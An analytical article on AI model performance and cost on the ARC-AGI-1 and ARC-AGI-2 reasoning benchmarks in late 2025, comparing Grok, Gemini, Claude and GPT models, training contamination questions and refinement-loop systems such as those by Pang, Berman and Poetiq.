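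Two other companies were catching up with xAI, so the field as a whole was improving despite the flat record. OpenAI's main model went from 6.5% with o3 in June to 17.6% with GPT-5.1 in November. That 11-point gain is 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet model went from 5.9% to 13.6%, though the later result used twice the token limit. In June no company had a model above 9%, and by mid-November three companies had one above 13%.

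xAI attributed Grok 4's success to having ten times the reinforcement-learning compute of any rival. If that is true, its rivals either closed the compute gap within four months or caught up with less. Either way, xAI had no lasting advantage on this benchmark.

Longer reasoning helped the others catch up. The *Addendum* observes that GPT-5.1's score rose suddenly between medium and high effort, and Sonnet 4.5's between token limits of 16,000 and 32,000. OpenAI charged the same price per token for GPT-5.1 as for GPT-5, so the rise in cost per task from $0.73 to $1.17 means that GPT-5.1 wrote about 60% more tokens. Length can't explain the whole gain, because o3 at high effort had already written about 104,000 tokens per task, nearly as many as GPT-5.1, and scored only 6.5%.

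### What the scores cost

In its June review, ARC Prize warned that developers can raise accuracy by spending more, and that "naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science". For example, they can run the whole chain of reasoning several times in parallel and choose an answer by vote. Each added method like this tended to raise accuracy but make a system much less efficient.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which used parallel computing to improve accuracy, cost roughly ten times as much per task as GPT-5 and scored about eight points higher. It did better than its predecessor o3-pro, whose extra computing had brought no gain over o3. A month later, GPT-5.1 came within a point of GPT-5 Pro at about a sixth of the cost.

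GPT-5.1 also cost 46% less per task than Grok 4 for a similar score. More than half of this saving came from OpenAI's lower price of $10 per million output tokens, compared with xAI's $15. At xAI's price, GPT-5.1 would have cost about $1.75 per task. Sonnet 4.5 is easier to compare with Grok 4 because Anthropic charged the same as xAI for both input and output tokens. Sonnet 4.5 cost about $0.80 per task, so it therefore used little more than a third as many tokens as Grok 4, and it scored only two points lower.

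The cost per solved task fell from about $22 for Opus 4 in June to $14 for Grok 4 and under $7 for GPT-5.1. This measure makes weak models look better, because they solve only the easiest tasks and spend little on the rest. GPT-5 Nano, for example, cost about $1.20 per solved task but solved only three. Opus 4 was the weakest of the three models compared here and still cost the most per solved task, so this bias does not explain the fall in cost.

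None of these models had the best overall result by November. Two refinement systems that ran Grok 4 in a loop had appeared, and the better of them on ARC-AGI-2 scored 29.4% at $30.40 per task, according to TechRound's *Will Elon Musk's Next Grok Model Reach AGI*. Kamradt's remark that Grok 4 outperformed the Kaggle entries was also out of date. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition drew 1,455 teams and that the winning entry scored 24% on the private set. That entry cost about $0.20 per task, a tenth as much as Grok 4. The competition and the commercial tests used different tasks, so the full standard error applies, and the entry's six-point lead over GPT-5 Pro could be chance, though the difference in cost could not be. Commercial models have since become far cheaper relative to their performance. ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) gives xAI's later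 model a score of 67.1% at $0.76 per task, four times Grok 4's score for about a third of the cost.

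## Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think: 31% and 45%, November 2025

The single-model record on ARC-AGI-2 stayed near 18% until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 31.1% at $0.81 per task. The same day, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced a score of 45.1% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses far more computation on each question.

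Deep Think cost about $77 per task, according to TBPN Digest's *Google launches Gemini 3, doubling state of the art on ARC-AGI v2* (2025). This is a weak source because it summarizes a talk show, but the figure is consistent with other reporting. Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* that Deep Think's spending was 100 times that of Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task | Cost per solved ARC-AGI-2 task |
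|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | 33.0% | 3.8% | $0.81 | $21 |
| GPT-5 Pro | about 70% | about 18% | about $7 | about $39 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 72.8% | 17.6% | $1.17 | $6.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 31.1% | $0.81 | $2.60 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | 87.5% | 45.1% | about $77 | about $171 |

Neither gain is likely to be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.1 by 13.5 points, or about 16 tasks, which is 2.5 standard errors. Deep Think led Gemini 3 Pro by 14 points, or 2.3 standard errors.

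Google had been well behind its rivals on this benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.8% in June, though Google DeepMind lists a verified score of 4.9% for it. Gemini 3 Pro solved at least six times as many tasks, at the same cost per task as Gemini 2.5 Pro's June run. It also scored slightly higher than the best refinement system built on Grok 4, which reached 29.4%.

Gemini 3 Pro solved far more tasks than GPT-5.1 and apparently wrote less, so longer reasoning does not explain its lead. Google charged $12 per million output tokens, so the $0.81 spent per task pays for at most 68,000 tokens. The same calculation gives 117,000 for GPT-5.1. The comparison is rough because companies divide text into tokens in different ways.

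### What Google has said about Deep Think

An earlier version of Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that this version explored several possible solutions at once and combined them before answering, rather than following a single chain of reasoning.

Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, from August 2025, has the fullest description of Deep Think, but it covers the version based on Gemini 2.5. That version generates many ideas in parallel and can revise or merge them as it goes. Google also gave it more time to reason and trained it with reinforcement learning to use that time.

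A simple calculation shows why parallel reasoning can help. Suppose that one chain has a 10% chance of solving a task. If eight chains were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%

In practice the gain is smaller, because chains from the same model tend to fail on the same tasks and the system still has to pick out the right answer. Picking is easier on ARC tasks than on most problems, because a proposed rule must reproduce every demonstration output, which wrong rules often fail to do.

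Google has not disclosed how many chains Deep Think runs, how long each one is, or how it chooses among them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes Deep Think only as an optional setting that improves performance on complex problems. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* lists the underlying model's parameter count and training methods as undisclosed.

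ARC Prize calculated Deep Think's cost of $77 per task from Gemini 3 Pro's prices. At those prices, $77 would pay for about 6.4 million output tokens. Gemini 3 Pro can write at most about 64,000 tokens in one reply, so Deep Think's output was equivalent to about 100 maximum-length replies per task, spread over two attempts and the occasional second test grid. The number of chains can't be inferred from this total, since Deep Think may run many short chains or several rounds of longer ones.

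### The score included code execution

Hassabis and his co-authors label Deep Think's 45.1% "with code execution, ARC Prize Verified", and Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, also says the model used code execution. But both posts give its score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Google DeepMind's table has no note about code beside Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%, which fits ARC Prize's default of testing without tools.

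Code execution is useful on these puzzles because a model can write its proposed rule as a short program, run it on the demonstration inputs, and compare the results with the correct outputs cell by cell. If they differ, the model can fix the program or drop the rule. Once they match, the program can produce the test output without the copying errors a model may make when writing out hundreds of cells itself.

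Google had already built a system that worked roughly this way. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes several Gemini agents that each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and improved their solutions using the results of all the attempts. Doshi says Gemini 3 Deep Think builds on the variants that entered this contest and the Olympiad, but she doesn't say how much of the contest system it kept.

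Doshi attributes Deep Think's benchmark results to parallel reasoning. That may be largely right, but Google's posts give no ARC-AGI-2 score for Deep Think without code execution, or for Gemini 3 Pro with it, so nobody outside Google can tell how much of the 14-point gain came from parallel reasoning, longer reasoning or code execution. Code execution also makes comparing Deep Think with GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 somewhat unfair, if they had no tools. Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% is a better measure of Google's lead over those models.

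Running all 120 tasks cost about $9,100 more with Deep Think than with Gemini 3 Pro. Deep Think solved about 17 more tasks, so each additional solved task cost about $540.

### 96 tokens and 138,000 tokens

ARC Prize's December review used task 4cd1b7b2 as an example of how differently the two systems reason. Gemini 3 Pro solved it with 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000, over 1,400 times as many. At Gemini 3 Pro's prices, the reasoning cost about a tenth of a cent for Gemini 3 Pro and $1.66 for Deep Think. Chollet and colleagues identify the task as one from ARC-AGI-1, the easier benchmark.

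ARC Prize used the example to argue that a chain of reasoning works like a program written in ordinary language, and that a longer chain leaves more room to explore and check ideas. But Gemini 3 Pro didn't need that room here, so the example instead shows that a high-effort system can use a long chain on a task that a short one can solve. Chollet and his co-authors acknowledge that higher reasoning modes use more tokens even when the task doesn't require them. ARC Prize had seen the same waste with o3 in April.

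The ratio of 1,400 is far from typical. Across ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.49 per task. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* gives a presumed cost of $44.26 for Deep Think, 90 times as much. At $12 per million tokens, these averages come to about 41,000 tokens for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.7 million for Deep Think. So Deep Think used far fewer tokens than usual on 4cd1b7b2, even if the 138,000 tokens cover only one of its two attempts. It seems to have adjusted its token use to the task's difficulty, though much less sharply than Gemini 3 Pro did.

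The scores on all 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks suggest that long reasoning helps on hard tasks, with the reservation about code. A single task cannot show whether it does. It also cannot show how often a model succeeds with so little reasoning, particularly as ARC Prize presumably chose a striking case.

It is also unclear why 96 tokens were enough. ARC Prize discusses the task openly, so it is almost certainly public, and Gemini 3 Pro may have seen it in training, which would have reduced the reasoning needed. Deep Think's reasoning on another task used ARC's standard colour names, which the prompt had not mentioned, so the underlying model had probably seen ARC data.

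### Why the result was a preview

ARC Prize marked Deep Think's result on its leaderboard as a preview, a label for unofficial results that may rest on incomplete testing. When Google announced the score, only safety testers had access to Deep Think. The model had no public price, so ARC Prize calculated its costs using Gemini 3 Pro's prices, called the costs provisional, and said it would retest the model after release.

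This is still compatible with Google's phrase "ARC Prize Verified", because ARC Prize had checked the score, though on a version that the public could not yet use. If the testing was incomplete, the score is more likely to be too low than too high, because the leaderboard's rule is to mark missing answers as wrong. The full run would have cost about $9,240, under the leaderboard's $10,000 limit.

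Google released Deep Think to AI Ultra subscribers through the Gemini app on 4 December. The subscription has no per-token price, so the cost remained unclear. In its review of the year, scheduled for 5 December, ARC Prize named Claude Opus 4.5 the top verified commercial model, with 37.6% at $2.20 per task. It did not explain why it passed over Deep Think's 45.1%, but the preview label is the likely reason.

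Leaving Deep Think out made little difference to conclusions about accuracy, because its 7.5-point lead over Opus 4.5 could be chance. It also cost about 35 times as much per task as Opus 4.5. ARC Prize also listed refinement systems separately. One of these, which the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% for about $30 per task.

Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* (2026) reports a much higher score of 84.6%, but for a later version of Deep Think than the November preview. *Gemini Takes the Lead* (2026) reports that this version ran on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

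### Mistakes on the easier benchmark

Gemini 3 Pro's lead was much smaller on ARC-AGI-1, where it scored 75%, about two points above GPT-5.1. Deep Think scored 87.5%, roughly matching o3-preview's high-compute result from almost a year earlier.

Mike Knoop, the co-founder of ARC Prize, was puzzled that Deep Think solved 45% of ARC-AGI-2 but still missed about one in eight ARC-AGI-1 tasks. According to TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC-AGI results* (2025), he had assumed that any system able to solve half of ARC-AGI-2 would solve practically all of ARC-AGI-1. Knoop said that Gemini 3 made obvious mistakes on dozens of tasks that people solve quickly, and that reasoning systems sometimes gave the right rule but then failed to follow it.

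He also noticed that the ARC-AGI-1 tasks Deep Think failed had relatively large grids, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever*. Exact scoring would produce this pattern even if the model understood every rule. A model that gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, independently, would complete about 90% of 10-by-10 grids correctly but only 41% of 30-by-30 grids. This explanation is weaker if Deep Think could also run code on ARC-AGI-1, since a correct program fills a large grid as reliably as a small one.

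### Gemini 3 Flash

In December, about a month after Gemini 3 Pro, Google released Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper and faster model. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 33.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.23 per task. Its 2.5-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro amounts to three tasks and could easily be luck, but it cost 72% less.

Earlier cheap models such as GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4 Fast had fallen far behind their full-sized counterparts on ARC-AGI-2. Flash had the advantage of starting from a strong model, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* describes it as based on Gemini 3 Pro. Its score therefore shows that once Google had a model at this level, it could cut the cost quickly without losing accuracy on these puzzles, but it is not independent evidence that such results had become easy to reach.

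Flash did even better on ARC-AGI-1, scoring 84.7% at $0.17 per task. That is within three points of Deep Think's score at about 1/260 of Deep Think's presumed cost. On ARC-AGI-2, Flash was 11.5 points behind Deep Think.

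## Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2: 38% and 54%, November and December 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, six days after Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per task. OpenAI followed on 11 December with GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9% at about $1.90 per task, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task.

| Model | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task | Cost per solved ARC-AGI-2 task |
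|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | High effort | 72.8% | 17.6% | $1.17 | $6.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64,000-token thinking budget | 80.0% | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | Extra-high effort | 86.2% | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | High effort | – | 54.2% | $15.72 | $29.00 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Extra-high effort | 90.5% | – | – | – |

GPT-5.2 solved about 18 more tasks than Opus 4.5, a lead of 2.4 standard errors, and cost slightly less. Opus 4.5 led Gemini 3 Pro by only 6.5 points, which could be due to chance, and cost 2.7 times as much per task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes Opus 4.5's results on both benchmarks as the best so far, but its comparison excludes "deep thinking" models such as Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had scored higher on both.

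### How long Opus 4.5 reasoned

Opus 4.5 often used much less than its 64,000-token thinking budget. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens, so $2.20 per task buys at most 88,000 tokens. If a third of the tasks have a second test grid, and each grid gets two attempts, the average answer used about 33,000 tokens, or about half the budget. A larger budget could have changed only the answers that reached the limit, presumably those on the hardest tasks.

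In June, ARC Prize had limited Opus 4 to 16,000 tokens per answer. The same limit would have cut at least half of what Opus 4.5 wrote. Anthropic charted Opus 4.5's ARC-AGI-2 scores at a range of token budgets, and its 37.6% score came with a budget of 64,000. Scores typically level off as reasoning time increases, according to ARC Prize's guide to the leaderboard.

Opus 4.5 used some of its tokens to check its own work. In one excerpt that ARC Prize published, the model detects that its current solution may break one of the puzzle's constraints and searches for another arrangement.

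Opus 4.5 wrote over three times as many tokens per task as Opus 4 but cost only 14% more. Anthropic had charged $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4, so its $1.93 per task covered fewer than 26,000 tokens. Some of the rise in score from 8.6% to 37.6% may therefore come from the looser limit rather than improvements in the model, but the two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much.

Comparisons with other companies' models suggest that length was not the main reason. The table below estimates token counts from cost and price, so its figures are rough upper limits.

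| Model | Tokens per task | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 26,000 | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53,000 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68,000 | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88,000 | 37.6% |
| o3 (high) | 104,000 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 117,000 | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high) | 136,000 | 52.9% |
| Grok 4 | 140,000 | 15.9% |

Opus 4.5 solved nearly six times as many tasks as o3 while generating less text, and GPT-5.2 solved more than three times as many as Grok 4 while generating about the same amount.

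Reasoning effort still affects scores, but strong models now do well even at low settings. LLM Reference's *ARC-AGI-2*, a comparison page that takes its scores from ARC Prize's data file, lists five settings for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The model scored 86.7% at low effort, 93.8% at extra-high, where it cost $0.98 per task, and 92.5% at maximum. Moving from low to extra-high halved the number of failures, but o3's score had more than tripled between low and high.

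### What Anthropic said about training on ARC tasks

Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and reported doing no training specifically for ARC-AGI-2. The original system card said Opus 4.5 was trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. According to a correction dated 24 November, Anthropic had mixed the public training and test tasks together and drawn the training data from the reshuffled collection.

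The original card also charted ARC-AGI-1 scores on the public test tasks. The model had trained on material from the same collection, so those scores were poor evidence of its ability. Anthropic replaced them with ARC Prize's semi-private scores, which came from tasks the model had not trained on.

The correction doesn't change the 37.6% score, because ARC Prize measured it on semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. But "no training specifically for ARC-AGI-2" is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because the two benchmarks share a format. Opus 4.5 had therefore been trained on puzzles of this type, though not on the ones designed to defeat reasoning models.

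Opus 4.5's web data also ran to May 2025, two months after ARC Prize published the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Anthropic filtered the training data for copies of benchmarks. One filter dropped any document that shared more than 40% of its 20-token sequences with a test. Such filters miss material in an unexpected format, and Anthropic found that questions and solutions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had got through. On one AIME problem, Opus 4.5 derived a fraction that would have given the wrong answer, then wrote the correct answer, 237, apparently from memory. A model could not have memorised the semi-private ARC tasks from the web unless they had leaked.

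### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 came out four weeks after GPT-5.1, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* suggests that Google's results had pushed OpenAI to respond quickly. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, triple GPT-5.1's 17.6%. The gain of about 42 tasks, or 6.2 standard errors, was larger than Google's from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 at different levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at "xhigh" (extra-high), a fifth level introduced with that model. GPT-5.1's highest level was "high". Comparing each model at its highest setting is fair to a customer, but the difference in scores includes any gain from the new setting.

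However, the new setting added little to the amount of text. OpenAI raised the price of output from $10 to $14 per million tokens, so GPT-5.2's $1.90 per task pays for about 136,000 tokens, 16% more than GPT-5.1's 117,000. Most of the 62% rise in cost per task came from the higher price. It seems unlikely that 16% more text could triple a score without a better model.

OpenAI said at launch that GPT-5.2, despite its higher price per token, often cost less for a given level of quality because it needed fewer tokens. It based this on tests of agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. On ARC-AGI-2 the model used slightly more tokens per task, but the cost per solved task still fell from $6.65 to $3.59. Gemini 3 Pro was still cheaper per solved task, at $2.60, though it solved far fewer tasks.

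OpenAI disclosed very little about what it had changed. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI's claim of "improvements across the board, including in pretraining", and lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. OpenAI's launch post attributes the benchmark gains to stronger multi-step reasoning and more reliable problem solving, but does not explain what produced these improvements. The post names the types of Nvidia chip in the company's training infrastructure but does not say how much computing went into GPT-5.2.

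GPT-5.2's later knowledge cutoff, which the software developer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out, supports the mention of pretraining. The cutoff is the date at which a model's training text ends. It was 30 September 2024 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and the end of August 2025 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was therefore trained on newer text, and was probably more than GPT-5.1 with additional reinforcement learning.

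The later cutoff also matters for contamination. The public ARC-AGI-2 tasks came out between the two cutoffs, so GPT-5.2's pretraining text could include them, unlike GPT-5.1's. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on public ARC tasks, but it didn't say in its post whether it did the same with GPT-5.2.

### GPT-5.2 Pro

GPT-5.2 Pro's 54.2% was the highest score for a single model in 2025. Its lead over ordinary GPT-5.2 was 1.3 points, or between one and two tasks. The standard error of the gap is

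√((0.529 × 0.471 + 0.542 × 0.458) / 120) = 6.4 points

so the lead is a fifth of a standard error. It also falls far short of the six tasks that the coin-toss test requires. The scores give no reason to think that Pro was better at these puzzles, and it cost about eight times as much. A full run of 120 tasks came to roughly $1,890 with Pro and $230 without, or about $1,000 for each additional task solved.

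Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score may understate what it could do, because OpenAI reports it at high effort and the ordinary model's at extra-high. The post gives no reason for the difference. Cost alone doesn't seem to explain it, since the high-effort run used less than a fifth of ARC Prize's $10,000 limit. On ARC-AGI-1, where both models ran at extra-high effort, Pro scored 90.5% and the ordinary model 86.2%. That difference of about four tasks in 100 could also be due to chance.

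GPT-5.2 Pro cost more than ordinary GPT-5.2 entirely because of its higher price per token. OpenAI charged $168 per million output tokens for Pro, 12 times the ordinary price. At that rate, $15.72 buys about 94,000 tokens, fewer than ordinary GPT-5.2 generated. Pro presumably used more computation per billed token, for example by running several chains of reasoning and returning one answer, but OpenAI has not published how it works.

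Ordinary GPT-5.2 also compared well with other expensive systems. It scored almost three times as high as GPT-5 Pro for about a quarter of the cost. It beat Deep Think by 7.8 points at about a fortieth of the cost, though that gap in scores could be due to chance. It came within about a point of Poetiq's refinement system, which cost about $30 per task with Gemini 3 Pro and around twice that with Opus 4.5.

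### The 390-fold fall in cost

OpenAI gave more prominence to GPT-5.2 Pro's result on ARC-AGI-1. The model was the first to pass 90% on that benchmark, and OpenAI calculated that it did so at about 1/390 of the cost of o3-preview, which had scored 87% a year earlier. Vahdati and colleagues give the costs per task as $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro and about $4,500 for o3-preview.

The $4,500 is an estimate that matches o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. At o3's price of $8, the same tokens would have cost about $460 per task, and the cost would have fallen 40-fold. At o1-pro's price, it would have fallen nearly 3,000-fold. The fall was large at any of these prices, but 390-fold is only one of several defensible figures.

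Vahdati and colleagues think the fall in cost is largely due to less parallel computing, which is plausible because o3-preview's high-compute run used 1,024 samples per task. But fewer samples alone can't explain the fall, because GPT-5.2 Pro cost less than half as much as o3-preview's six-sample run and scored 15 points higher.

### The distance between the two benchmarks

Between o3 in June and GPT-5.1 in mid-November, OpenAI's score rose by 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 11 on ARC-AGI-2, so the ARC-AGI-2 score stayed about 55 points lower. GPT-5.2 then gained 13 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 35 on ARC-AGI-2, which narrowed the gap to 33 points.

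At the other two companies, the gap in points between a model's scores on the two benchmarks grew, even though both scores improved. Opus 4's scores were 27 points apart, and Opus 4.5's were 42 apart. The gap in points is misleading here because it has to be small when a model does badly on both tests or well on both.

Odds avoid this problem. If p is the share of tasks a model solves, its odds of solving a task are p/(1 − p). Dividing its odds on ARC-AGI-1 by its odds on ARC-AGI-2 shows how much harder the second benchmark was for that model. A result of 1 would mean the two were equally hard.

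| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Distance in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 60.8% | 6.5% | 54 | 22 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 65.7% | 9.9% | 56 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 72.8% | 17.6% | 55 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high) | 86.2% | 52.9% | 33 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.0% | 3.8% | 29 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 31.1% | 44 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4 (16k) | 35.7% | 8.6% | 27 | 6 |
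| Claude Opus 4.5 (64k) | 80.0% | 37.6% | 42 | 7 |

On this measure, ARC-AGI-2 became relatively easier for OpenAI's models with every release, and for Google's as well. The ratio hardly changed for Anthropic's Opus models. Opus 4 had done unusually well on ARC-AGI-2 for a model so weak on ARC-AGI-1, though that impression is based on about ten solved tasks. By December, the newest models from all three companies had ratios of 6 or 7.

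These results are hard to reconcile with the survey by Vahdati and colleagues, which reports that systems of every type score two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1 and treats this as a sign of a fundamental weakness in combining rules. That was true of Opus 4.5, but o3 had scored nine times lower, GPT-5.1 four times lower, and GPT-5.2 only 1.6 times lower. Because the drop varies so much between models, it is poor evidence of a fixed limit.

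The survey also argues that frontier models narrowed the gap between their ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores only by increasing their costs by orders of magnitude. However, GPT-5.2 narrowed the gap by 22 points compared with GPT-5.1 and cost 73 cents more per task. The gap has since almost closed. As of November 2026, ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

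## Programs that make a model check and revise its answers

From September to mid-November 2025, two individual developers, Eric Pang and Jeremy Berman, held the highest verified scores on ARC-AGI-2. Each wrote a program that called xAI's Grok 4 many times per task, tested the model's proposals and asked it for better ones. By early December, the startup Poetiq had used a similar method with Gemini 3 Pro and scored 54%.

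### How a refinement loop works

ARC Prize calls this kind of procedure a refinement loop. It repeatedly turns one candidate program into a slightly better one, guided by a feedback signal. On an ARC task it usually goes like this:

1. The model reads the demonstration pairs and proposes a rule, often as a short Python program.
2. The software applies the rule to each demonstration input and compares the result with the correct output, cell by cell.
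3. If every output matches, the software applies the rule to the test input and submits the result.
4. If some cells are wrong, the software shows the model its rule and the errors and asks for a revision. It then goes back to step 2, until a rule fits or the budget runs out.

Suppose the hole-counting puzzle from the first section is a demonstration pair, and the model first proposes matching shapes by the number of empty cells inside them. Both lower shapes contain two empty cells, so the program gives both of them colour 2. Comparing this result with the correct output shows that 71 of the 81 cells are right and that the ten wrong ones all belong to the wide shape, which should have colour 1. The wide shape has a single hole two cells across, so the model can now propose counting separate holes instead, and this rule reproduces the whole output.

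The version by Qiu and colleagues always revises its latest program and keeps the two that reproduce the most demonstrations. If no program fits within a fixed number of rounds, it falls back on the best.

ARC tasks suit this method because each one comes with a few solved examples. Software can check a proposed rule exactly against those examples, with very little computation and without knowing the test answer. ARC Prize thinks AI can reliably automate a field if it has a checkable signal like this and the underlying model already knows enough about the subject. Many kinds of work, such as drafting contracts, don't meet the first condition because there is no single correct version for a program to compare the output with.

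### Rules that fit every example and still fail

A rule can reproduce every demonstration and still be wrong. If every hole in the demonstrations were one cell wide, a rule that counts empty cells would give the same results as one that counts holes. The loop would find no errors and stop, but the rule would fail on a test grid with a wider hole. Qiu and colleagues describe a similar mistake, in which a program treats two points as connected only if they are two steps apart, when the real rule allows a path of any length. The program runs as written, so ordinary debugging doesn't reveal the mistake.

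The more rules a program tries, the more likely it is to find a wrong one that fits every demonstration. Suppose a wrong rule has an independent 10% chance of reproducing each of three demonstrations. It then reproduces all three with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. A search through ten wrong rules will almost never find one that fits, but a search through 8,000 will find about eight. False fits are probably more common than this estimate suggests, because a wrong rule that reproduces one demonstration is more likely to reproduce the next.

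With only two submissions allowed, a system that finds several fitting rules has to choose among them. Systems usually take a vote, on the assumption that correct rules will produce the same grid and wrong ones will produce different grids. Land (2026) argues in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* that voting fails on the hardest tasks, where the correct answer is often in the minority among the candidates. Land's system has a model read all the candidates' reasoning together and pick two. On the public evaluation set, this solved seven more test cases than a majority vote over the same candidates.

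### Eric Pang's growing library

The forerunners of these systems ran on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per task and chose among them by their results on the examples. Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, cut the number to at most 500 by using the best programs to prompt for better ones.

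Pang thought both methods were wasteful because they started every task from scratch. A system that has worked out how to make objects fall in one puzzle ought to be able to reuse that in another. Pang's system, described in the code repository *arc_agi* by ctpang, therefore keeps a library of programs. The idea comes from DreamCoder, a 2020 system that alternates between solving problems and adding to its stock of functions. DreamCoder stores the parts its solutions have in common, whereas Pang's system stores whole programs, including ones that only partly solved their task.

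For each new task, the software first runs every library program on the demonstrations. It gives each program a score s, which is its accuracy on whole grids plus its average accuracy on cells. It then draws two programs at random with probability proportional to e^s, so better programs are more likely to be drawn, but weaker ones still can be. Grok 4 receives the two programs, along with the differences between their outputs and the correct ones, and writes a new program. The best new program joins the library.

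Pang built the library by requesting one program for each of the 1,000 public training tasks. Some requests timed out or returned invalid code, which left 538 programs. The system then went through the semi-private set twice, requesting five programs per task each time, and scored 26.0%. Grok 4 alone had scored 15.9%.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the cost of the whole test run as $476, or $3.97 per task. This presumably excludes the training run, which requested nearly as many programs. At the same price per program, training would have added about $400 and brought the cost to roughly $7 per task, though anyone who reuses the library pays for training only once.

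The library's contribution is hard to determine because Pang gives no score for the finished system without it. Ten attempts with feedback might have beaten a single run of Grok 4 even without a library.

### Jeremy Berman's rules in English

Berman's second system reached 29.4% about two weeks after Pang's result. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman explains that the earlier approach of evolving Python programs stopped making progress on ARC-AGI-2 because many of the rules required unwieldy, brittle code. The new system evolves plain-English instructions instead.

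Grok 4 first writes 30 sets of instructions for a task. To test them, other calls to Grok 4 follow each set on the demonstration inputs, treating each input as if it were the test. A set gets full credit for each correct grid and partial credit for the share of correct cells in an incorrect one. If no set is perfect, the model revises each of the top five separately, using a text diagram of the wrong cells. If that also fails, the model sees the five best sets together and writes five new ones that combine their strengths, after which the system stops, having produced 40 sets in total.

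Prompts with more than two sets of instructions often exceeded Grok 4's token limit. The model also sometimes reasoned worse when given more context.

Running a Python program takes almost no computation, but testing a set of English instructions on one demonstration takes a call to a language model. On a task with three demonstrations, checking 40 sets of instructions takes 120 calls, on top of the 36 prompts that produce them. Pang's system needs ten calls in all. The check is also less exact, because Grok 4 might misapply a correct rule, or fill a gap in a vague one and make that rule look better than it is.

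Berman's system cost $30.40 per task, nearly eight times as much as Pang's, and scored 3.4 points higher. The difference is about four tasks, too few to show that English worked better than Python. The limit Berman reached with code probably came from the models or the particular search, since Poetiq's system also writes code and did far better within three months.

### Poetiq's solver

Poetiq announced its first results on 20 November 2025, two days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Its solver has the model write code for each task, runs the code, and has the model fix any errors. It then combines the results of several independent runs. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence*, the software also monitors its own progress and stops once it has a satisfactory answer.

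ARC Prize ran the Gemini 3 Pro version of Poetiq's system on the semi-private set and verified a score of 54% at $30.57 per task. Gemini 3 Pro alone had scored 31.1% at $0.81 per task. Poetiq's system scored nine points higher than Gemini 3 Deep Think, a difference that could be due to chance, and cost 40% as much per task.

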